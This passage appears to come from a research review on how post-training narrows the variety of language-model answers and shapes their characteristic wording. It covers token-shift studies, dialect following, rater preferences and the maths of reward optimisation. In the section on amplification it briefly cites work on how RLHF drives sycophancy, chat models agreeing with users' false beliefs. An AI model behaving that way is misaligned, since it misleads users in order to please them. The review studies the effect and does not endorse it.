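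The high share for precise instructions makes sense, because an instruction such as a word limit doesn't restrict the content. Two correct answers can be completely different, so removing incorrect ones needn't reduce variety much. The low share for HumanEval is less reliable, because the base model rarely solved those problems, so there were few correct programs to compare. More generally, a problem counts towards the second column only if the model solved it at least twice. For the base model, these will tend to be the easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions, so the comparison could understate the narrowing.

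Less varied answers reduce the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 answers per problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to just over 93%, because its answers to each problem were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. If a model's most common answer is the misconception, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

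Stories have no correct answer, so this split is impossible for them. The judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, although both models had lost 63% of their semantic diversity. A reader who sees one story is probably better off with the chat model, and only someone who reads many would notice the lost diversity.

### Contested topics and suppressed reasoning

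The results from Karouzos and colleagues don't show that post-training narrows answers about values more than other answers. The Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, whose prompts concern values and other subjects on which people disagree. But it lost 80% on one-sentence news summaries, which hardly involve values, and only 48% on WildBench, which Karouzos and colleagues also treat as a test of value pluralism. They nonetheless name PRISM and TruthfulQA as the tasks with the steepest losses, and argue that two teachers can't represent the range of views such questions call for.

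They also don't show which opinions disappeared. On PRISM, the contradiction score fell from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. So Think's answers still conflicted on balance, even though their embeddings had moved close together. One would have to label the position each answer takes to distinguish different points of view from inconsistency.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers lack variety because the model reasons first, which could lead every attempt to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They report that diversity increased slightly for stories and precise instructions but not for any other task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

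Their own figures contradict this for summaries:

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

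Without reasoning, the model regained most of the lost diversity in two kinds of summary and about a fifth of it in the third. But summary quality fell sharply. The share of CNN/DailyMail summaries that the judge preferred to the reference dropped from 98% to 50%, so much of the regained variety may come from summaries that fail in different ways. On the other 12 tasks, the scores rose only slightly or fell. The conclusion about the weights still holds, particularly for contested topics.

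### Similar answers from different companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, suggests that a user who finds one model's answers repetitive may not get much more variety from another company's model. It compares answers to open-ended requests taken from real use, both within a model and between models. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it reports that the answers of many models fall into just two clusters.

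Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They reanalysed the metaphors with several methods, including labelling each answer by what it compares time to, and none supported the description of two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compares how similar answers are when they share a prompt and when their prompts are unrelated. Any two metaphors about time will be more similar to each other than to a recipe, whoever wrote them. They conclude that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some effect remains, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Answers from many different people to the same prompts would be a better baseline.

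Similarity between companies' chat models, even if confirmed, might not come from post-training. The companies train on overlapping web text, so their base models may already favour the same metaphors. Post-training could increase the similarity when developers use other developers' models as teachers, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Separating the two effects would require running the same test on the base models, but the companies don't publish those for their flagship products.

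Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more diverse, so they also reject the claim that only changes to training can fix the problem. How well this works may depend on how far training has gone. In the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, the longer a model trained towards one side of a value question, the less often it followed an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. In most of the failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the side it was told to take. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged.

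## Which stage changes the wording, and how much could a prompt do alone?

A pretraining corpus contains plenty of polite, well-organised explanations, so a base model can already write something like a chat model's prose. Perhaps post-training only makes that style the default, and the right prompt would bring it out without further training. One way to test this is to check, at each token of a chat model's answers, what its base model would have written instead. Repeating the test for different kinds of training also shows which kind changes the wording most.

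### How a base model ranks a chat model's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 questions at temperature 0. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, then recorded where it ranked the chat model's token. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

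The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The facts in an answer were mostly in tokens that the base model also ranked first. In one reply, these included the answer itself, "Chihuahua", and the breed's weight and length. The shifted tokens, those outside the base model's top three, mostly set the tone or organised the text, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some"), "cannot" and "sorry". They were most common near the start of an answer. Two chat models trained with SFT alone, Vicuna (built on Llama 2) and an early Mistral, gave similar results.

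Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that post-training mainly teaches a model a format and manner for talking to users, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after SFT on only 1,000 examples produced a good chat model.

Even a small share of shifted tokens can include many overused words. In the six-family study by Juzek and colleagues, the chat models used "furthermore" roughly one extra time per 650 words. If 5% of tokens are shifted, a text of that length has more than 30 shifted positions.

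A word's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes. Suppose the base model gives "however" a 30% chance at some position and the chat model gives it 90%. If "however" is the top choice for both, the position counts as unshifted, although at temperature 1 the chat model would use the word three times as often there.

The test also has the base model continue the chat model's own words. A base model will carry on in the same manner after "Thank you for asking! Here are", but it would rarely have begun an answer that way. The base model did not rank 22.3% of the tokens first, so the two models' answers at temperature 0 would diverge after four or five tokens on average, and probably sooner because the shifts cluster at the start. The method therefore shows how few token choices post-training has to change, but not how different the resulting texts are.

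### What examples in the prompt can do

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model behave like a chat model without training it. They put a general instruction and three example exchanges before each question. The example answers imitated ChatGPT's style. Each affirmed the question, gave some background, went through a detailed list and ended with an engaging summary that included a safety reminder. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their chat versions in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

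This shows that a base model can keep up the chat style once it has examples to copy. The researchers took the style of those examples from chat models, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary question would bring it out. They also note that people often disliked base models' answers after plainly written examples, even when the facts were right. The ratings didn't measure word frequencies, so the prompted base models may still have used quite different words from the chat models. The chat models that the base models matched date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

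Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the ranking test on Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B. They found that base models tend to give even their top token a low probability at the shifted positions. On school mathematics problems, when Llama 2's base version gave its top token a probability below 10%, the chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time.

They used this to steer the base models. Whenever the base model's top probability fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller chat model supplied the next word. It supplied only about 10% of the tokens, but the average score over 11 benchmarks came close to the large chat model's or passed it:

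| Family | Large base | Small chat | Large chat | Large base with small chat's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The scores measure correct answers rather than style, but they confirm that a few tokens can redirect the rest of a response. Those tokens still came from a post-trained model, and the large and small chat models didn't always agree on them. On open-ended requests, the large Llama 2 chat model's choice was among the small one's top three at 70% of the shifted positions, but for OLMo the figure was only 47%. So there doesn't seem to be a single assistant style that any post-training would bring out.

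### SFT shifts more tokens than RLVR

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with RLVR by training the base version of Qwen3 14B on the same mathematics problems with each method. The SFT model was trained on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3 32B. On average, its tokens ranked 10.6 places lower in the base model's list than in its own, compared with 0.98 places for the RLVR model. A few tokens from far down the list can dominate this average, but the divergence from the base model's output probabilities was also greater for SFT. It was 0.372 for SFT and 0.084 for RLVR on mathematics, and 0.283 and 0.019 on instructions unrelated to mathematics.

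SFT on mathematics also changed how the model wrote about other things. In one test, the researchers asked for a resignation e-mail to a boss. An SFT model trained on written-out reasoning produced 158 shifted tokens, including many instances of "Wait", while the RLVR model produced 14. Part of that gap is due to length, because the SFT model wrote down its reasoning before the e-mail.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used Lin and colleagues' categories to compare SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems:

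| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base to chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which reflect how the training examples were phrased. After reinforcement learning, the few shifted words were mostly terms like "count" and "sum". Zhang and colleagues started from models that were already chat models, yet a further round of SFT on new data shifted nearly as many tokens as Llama 2's whole move from base to chat. A chat model's style can therefore still change with more training.

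Their reinforcement learning included a small KL penalty, which might explain why so little changed, but *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a similar pattern without one. The team measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 32B at every token of their answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after a permissive form of RLVR with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after a stricter form. The changes were concentrated at the start of answers and, to a lesser degree, at the end. SFT changed more positions, and those changes were spread throughout the answer.

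The few changes that RLVR made were important for accuracy. When the team replaced a small share of the base model's tokens with the RLVR model's choices, the base model gained most or all of the improvement. Putting the base model's choices into the RLVR model's output removed the improvement.

SFT moves more tokens in all three studies, but they don't show that this is inherent in the method. RLVR trains a model on its own answers, so it can only reinforce text that the model already produces at least occasionally. Huan and colleagues ran SFT on examples from another model. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the difference comes from the source of the text. It could be a lot, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the data affects the variety of answers more than the method does.

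The comparisons also leave out preference tuning. Their reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than answers that raters like, so they can't show whether RLHF or DPO changes a model's wording.

### Can RLVR still distort a model's language?

RLVR scores only the result, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this lets a model's language drift from ordinary usage. They mention DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this switching made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance.

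They define drift as the average over prompts of D(human‖model), which measures how badly the model predicts what people would write. They prove that drift has an upper limit under SFT but not under RLVR. SFT penalizes a model for giving any of the example texts a very low probability, which keeps the model within some distance of those texts. RLVR has no such penalty, because it gives the same reward to any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

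However, D(human‖model) also grows when a model merely becomes less varied. Suppose people solve a problem in two equally common ways, and the model almost always uses one, choosing the other with a probability of one in a million. The drift is then about 9 bits, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero, even if everything the model writes is perfect English.

The same problem weakens another of their theorems, which says that limiting drift must limit the reward. The best possible policy puts all its probability on the most likely answer, which counts as unlimited drift no matter how the model phrases its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning has to be less accurate.

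Their experiments are more informative about wording. They trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on school mathematics with SFT and with RLVR, five times each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave parts of it to three other small models, without the question, and checked how often those models predicted the answer it led to. The summary score, which is negative when RLVR reasoning is harder to follow than SFT reasoning, was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. The results hardly changed when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

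Sullivan and Koller think the difference depends on whether the task is new to the model. Qwen's base version could already solve the problems often and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. The Llama and Gemma base models solved hardly any, so they had to learn new behaviour during RLVR, and odd language could come with it. This would also explain why RLVR changed so few tokens in the other studies, since most of those results come from Qwen models. But three models are too few to establish the pattern. The SFT models had also learned from worked solutions in a standard format, which may simply have been more familiar to the reading models.

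This evidence concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Users do complain about odd wording in finished replies. Sullivan and Koller's example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude, is "Merge is owner-gated" for "Only owners can merge". Claude's training stages are private, so it is unknown whether RLVR causes this.

### Following a user's dialect, stage by stage

*Answering in the User's Variety* covers preference tuning as well, and uses everyday requests instead of mathematics problems. Its researchers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other forms with the same content, including British English, African American English (AAE), Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and informal Standard English. They then measured how far each model's replies followed the user's form. For British spelling, the score is:

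convergence = extra British spellings in replies to British requests / extra British spellings in those requests

Both counts are per 100 words and relative to the American version. If the British requests contain 3 more British spellings per 100 words than the American ones, and the replies contain 0.5 more, the score is 0.17. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. DPO therefore reduced the score slightly more than SFT did, and RLVR barely changed it. The variety of OLMo 2's answers, by contrast, fell far more during SFT than during DPO. Across the ten model lines tested, DPO lowered the score for spelling in nine and the score for informal language in all ten.

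The change from base model to SFT model is harder to interpret, because researchers usually change the prompt format at the same time. Prompts for chat models use a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.023 for following informal language in the study's main comparison, but 0.413 when the request was in the chat template. After DPO, the model scored 0.009. So the drop from base to DPO is either 0.014 or about 0.4, depending on the base model's prompt format. A base model may continue the template as if it were a transcript of two people chatting in the same tone, though the study doesn't test this.

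Every plain comparison of a base model with a chat model mixes the effects of SFT, preference tuning, RLVR and the prompt format. Comparing an SFT model with its DPO version, using the same template for both, removes the difference in prompt format. This comparison is the strongest evidence here that preference tuning changes wording.

Post-training seems to change what the model does by default more than what it can do. When asked to reply in AAE, the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% of that rate in its ordinary replies to AAE speakers. This supports a modest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, although the rate doesn't measure the quality of the requested AAE, and such imitation can be stereotyped.

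The base models already followed British spelling more than AAE grammar, so post-training didn't create that difference, though DPO may have reinforced it. The researchers took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and checked how DPO changed the probability of each. After they corrected for how likely each reply was before DPO, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten model lines. However, they chose this test after registering their plan, and the test they had registered gave a clear result in only two of the ten.

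Only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data contained recognisable dialect. Researchers retrained the 1B version with extra pairs in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs, 14% of the data, had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the training pairs. With 60,000, a third of the data, the model followed users' dialects more, but it also began using dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

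### The case for blaming the prompt

Mahapatra disputes that post-training is responsible for the "AI voice" at all. Mahapatra argues that the context shifts because assistant prompts mostly call for formal explanation, and that some features reinforce themselves. Once a heading appears, the text looks like a structured document, so more headings follow. A model could therefore overuse such features without any post-training. Mahapatra says the mechanism fits the results but that no experiment has confirmed it as the cause.

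The main evidence is a comparison of four pairs of models, all given the same 15 prompts asking for analysis or discussion. The figures are average overuse ratios over 24 features:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

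A high p-value means only that the test could not rule out chance. This test failed to detect a thirteenfold increase in OLMo, so its p-values are weak evidence for Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training adds no divergence. Four pairs are also too few for a simple count of rises and falls to reach significance. Even if all four averages had risen, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

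The test also has little statistical power because a few features dominate the averages. In the OLMo chat model, headings account for 84% of the total and "in conclusion" for another 10%. The heading ratio is 2,100, mainly because headings are so rare in the reference corpus, Dolma, where they appear about a dozen times in 30 million tokens. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus used for most of the other models, so the same OLMo outputs would have a heading ratio of about 2.6 if measured against the Pile.

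The one fall in the table also depends on a single feature. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the corpus rate, which makes up about 60% of its total. Without that phrase, its average would be about 5.2. The chat version's would be at least 7.3, even if "delve into" were its most overused feature. The average would then rise in all four pairs. (The Mistral pair is not a true match, since it compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 chat model.)

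A better analysis would directly compare the chat and base models' rates for each feature. The corpus rate would then cancel out, and rare features would no longer dominate the results.

Mahapatra's results support part of the argument. The newer base models, which had no post-training as assistants, overused these features by a factor of 3 to 12 on average. Post-training could have caused this only through chatbot text in the pretraining data. Llama's use of "delve into" shows that an expository prompt can make a base model produce one of the best-known chatbot phrases.

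Still, the prompt may not fully explain the overuse, even in base models. The small Pythia 410M, trained on the Pile, averaged only 1.1 times the corpus rate on the same prompts. If expository prompts were enough to cause overuse, Pythia should have shown it too. It may have been too small to respond properly to the prompts, or the newer base models may have learned the style from chatbot text, which the Pile lacks because it dates from 2020. Running the same prompts on larger Pythia models would help separate these explanations.

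### When both models continue the same text

Prompts explain the difference least well when base and chat models continue the same human text, because both then have the same context. Chat models still overused "furthermore" (in Juzek and colleagues' six model families) and participial clauses (in Reinhart and colleagues' Llama models) far more than their base versions did. The participial clauses also appeared in blogs and film scripts, so the conventions of explanatory prose can't explain them.

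Mahapatra has a point about words like "suggest", which base and chat models overused about equally. The prompts also differed in that only the chat models were told to return just the continuation, but that instruction is unlikely to have made them use "furthermore" much more often.

A prompt therefore seems to change a base model's style more easily than a chat model's. A few examples in the chat style can make a base model answer much like a chat model, but hundreds of words of human prose don't reliably make a chat model write like a person. The AAE result suggests that explicit requests may work better than examples, though nobody has tested the two on the same features.

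One could test how much the opening of an answer affects the wording of the rest by giving a base model only the first sentence of a chat model's answer and letting it continue. If the base model then used "furthermore" and participial clauses as often as the chat model does, post-training would mainly have changed how answers begin. If it used them at its usual rate, post-training must also have changed word choices later in the answer.

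## Why would slight preferences among raters become large changes in wording?

Juzek and Ward argue that models often use words like "underscore" because raters slightly prefer answers containing them, and preference tuning turns this slight preference into a strong habit. They tested the raters' preference in an experiment. The argument that training amplifies it is mathematical and rests on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

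### Do raters prefer chat-model words?

In a first attempt for their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written with and without words such as "delves" and "surpasses". The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without these words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest result was that raters disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The design may have caused some of this dislike, because ChatGPT had to use the words whether or not they fitted.

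For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward let the vocabulary vary naturally. They had the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B write 500 abstracts from keywords for each of 50 papers. They kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words and dropped any containing one of 21 well-known AI words, including "delve", which left 8,710. They then scored each abstract by adding up how much its words had increased in frequency from Llama's base version to its chat version. For each paper, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one. Of the pairs that matched in length, they used the 30 with the largest differences in score.

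The 400 recruits came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Each person judged up to 20 of the pairs. In the 4,039 usable ratings, people chose the version with more chat-model words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks that told them to click a particular button. Other online studies have had similar exclusion rates. People who click at random pull the result towards 50%, so removing them is reasonable. But Juzek and Ward also suspect that hurried raters take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed some of the people who behave most like real raters.

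The statistical evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, but it assumes that every rating is independent, and about 213 people each gave roughly 19 ratings on the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report a huge effect, but they tested the average preference against zero instead of 50%, the level expected by chance. In the same model, the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%, so the experiment is compatible with no preference at all.

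The pairs also differ more in vocabulary than two ordinary answers to the same prompt would, because each pair consists of the two extremes from about 170 abstracts. Raters would presumably care less about the smaller differences between ordinary answers. The richer versions may also have had other qualities that people liked, though Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and found no clear pattern.

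"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama, is a problem for this explanation. When the richer version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that people may have spotted the word and disliked it. But if raters had also disliked it during Llama's training, their choices would have made it rarer.

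### How training amplifies a preference

Suppose the 52.4% is real. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A gap of zero gives a preference of 50%. A preference of p means a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a preference of 52.4% corresponds to ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096.

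RLHF then looks for the output probabilities π that maximise the average score minus a KL penalty:

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every answer, which gives the optimum:

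π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

DPO aims at the same optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work with the ratio between two answers, which is easier to interpret:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

A gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the preferred version by e^0.96, or about 2.6, when β = 0.1, and by about 6.8 when β = 0.05. Raters chose that version barely more than half the time. But if the earlier model wrote both versions equally often, the new one would write the preferred version 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.05.

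Training in effect raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The first and third rows below show the ends of the interval for Juzek and Ward's result:

| Raters choosing the version | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.3% | −0.028 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 55.5% | 0.221 | 9.1 | 83 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 3,325 |

A β of 0.1 is realistic. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes choosing that value for DPO after a search over settings. But uncertainty that looks small in the first column becomes very large in the last, so we can't use the experiment to work out how much Llama's vocabulary should have changed.

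The calculation also assumes that the reward model recovers the raters' preference exactly, but a real reward model can exaggerate it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, adding a few biased examples, less than 1% of the data, to an otherwise balanced dataset gave reward models a strong preference for particular formats, and the language models trained against them exploited that preference.

Slight preferences also produce large changes only if training gets close to the optimum, and it may stop far short. In the Markdown experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, raters preferred answers with Markdown 73% of the time. If they liked the Markdown itself, the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of Markdown by more than 20,000, yet DPO barely changed how many answers contained it. Either the raters were mostly responding to something else in those answers, such as their length, or training moved the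 models only a small part of the way to the optimum. Both are likely in ordinary preference tuning too.

### From a whole abstract to one word

The gap of 0.096 is for a whole abstract. If the two versions differed in ten words that contributed equally, each word would account for 0.0096 of the gap. At β = 0.1, that would multiply the odds of using each word by only about 1.1.

One can also calculate how strong raters' preferences would have to be to produce the increases in Llama. To become 29 times as common at β = 0.1, "underscore" would need a reward of 0.1 × ln 29, or about 0.34. Raters would then have to choose an abstract with "underscore" over an otherwise identical one 58% of the time. For "nuanced" the figure is 61%, well above the 46.6% that Juzek and Ward found. A smaller β would lower these percentages, as would several rounds of preference tuning, each starting from the last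 model, because the increases from each round multiply.

But a word can also spread without raters caring about it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make clear. Their subject is why chat models agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any bounded measure g of an answer, such as whether it contains "furthermore". With the averages and covariance taken over π_ref's answers, it reads:

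change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average exp(r/β)

So a word becomes more common at the optimum if it tends to occur in highly rewarded answers, whatever earned them the reward.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are thorough and half are sketchy. "Furthermore" appears in 20% of the thorough answers and 5% of the sketchy ones, or 12.5% overall. Raters ignore the word but choose thorough answers 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, thorough answers rise to 88% of the total, and the share of answers containing "furthermore" rises to about 18%. That share can't exceed 20%, because nothing in this example makes thorough answers use the word more. This kind of side effect could explain a moderate increase in many words, but an 84-fold increase would require a kind of answer that was very rare before training and used the word very often.

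Zamaraeva and colleagues come closer to measuring a preference for a single phrase. In four public sets of preference data, they estimated how "rather than" changes an answer's odds of winning, after correcting for length. The odds ratios were 1.37 and 1.24 in the two sets that people judged, and 1.09 and 0.99 in the two that GPT models judged. At β = 0.1, these ratios are raised to the tenth power, which gives 23, 8.6, 2.4 and 0.9. The answers with "rather than" may also have been better in other ways, so the phrase itself may not account for the whole effect.

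The figure of 1.09 comes from the preference data for Tülu 3, whose checkpoints Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested. After SFT, 14 of the 91 papers that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote contained "rather than". If DPO had made the odds 2.4 times as high, about 26 would have contained it, but only 18 did, and 16 did after RLVR. This is a rare chance to compare the prediction with a result, but the counts are small and Tülu's actual settings may not match β = 0.1.

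Reward models seem to favor "rather than" more than people do. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with a "rather than" clause and replaced the clause with a different one of about the same length. Four open reward models scored the originals higher, with average gaps of 0.26 to 1.13 depending on the model. If their scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, those gaps correspond to preferring the original 56% to 76% of the time, compared with people's 52.4% preference for whole abstracts full of chat-model words. The content of the replacement clauses may explain some of the difference.

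### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour familiar wording in general. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is easy to process and to think it truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They use the probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for being typical:

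r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

(They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1, and training sharpens the original distribution. Suppose three equally useful jokes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 2, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. This works like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

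The evidence comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and measured how typical each answer was using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57, or 0.65 when they used a second base model, GLM 4.5. In four other datasets, base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer 54 to 62% of the time.

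Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clumsy or rambling answer is both less typical and less helpful, so some of what the study counts as bias may be good judgement. The comparison in the other four datasets didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of them.

A mismatch of units matters more. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ seems to be 6.7, which would wipe out nearly all variety. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of T tokens, the matching exponent is:

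γ = 1 + α / (βT)

For a 200-token answer this is only about 1.03, hardly any sharpening. For a ten-token answer it is 1.57. At β = 0.001 it would be 3.9 even for the 200-token answer. So typicality bias of the measured size could noticeably narrow the range of short answers, but it would narrow the range of long ones only if the KL penalty were very weak.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the chat model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When asked directly for a US state, a model kept giving California and Texas, but when asked for several states with probabilities, it gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. The model can evidently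 still produce varied answers. This would be true whatever had narrowed its default answers, so the remedy's success isn't evidence for typicality bias in particular.

### Can a rare word become common this way?

Sharpening never favours the less likely of two equally useful answers. If the base model prefers "a complex picture" to "a nuanced picture" in an otherwise identical answer, typicality bias makes "nuanced" even rarer. This seems to be the opposite of the effect needed to explain why rare words become more common.

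However, sharpening acts on whole answers, so a word can overtake a more common one if it always appears in the same sentence and the more common word is spread over many. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are the same sentence containing "underscore", and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten different sentences containing "show", at 6% each. With γ = 2, the "underscore" sentence rises from 40% to 82%. Even a word in 1% of answers would rise to about 9% if those answers were identical and the other 99% were spread evenly over a thousand different answers.

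This could help explain why set phrases become more common after post-training. It is a less convincing explanation for "nuanced", which Llama's base model hardly ever used, because the few continuations containing the word would have to be among the most likely ones for their prompts. It also fits poorly with words like "Thank" and "However", which the base model often ranked below its top three choices at the points where the chat version used them. One could test the idea by checking whether the base model assigns higher probability to answers with chat-model words than to its own typical answers.

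Without such stock sentences, a rare version needs a higher reward. From the ratio formula, GX-Chen and colleagues derive how much higher. A rare answer y₂ overtakes a common answer y₁ when:

r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) > β (log π_ref(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x))

If the earlier model writes the common version 99 times for every rare one, then at β = 0.1 the rare version needs a reward advantage of 0.46 to become equally common, which corresponds to 61% of raters preferring it. If SFT has already raised the rare version to one answer in ten, 55.5% is enough. Example answers could introduce a word, and a modest preference among raters could then make it the usual choice. Counting "underscore" in the answers of an open model such as Tülu 3 after each training stage would show whether this happens.

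### Why the optimum favours few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, apart from typicality bias, the training objective itself often concentrates a model on a few answers, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal model is more than 10^43 times as likely to give that answer as the other. A tiny and possibly accidental difference in scores then determines which answer the model gives.

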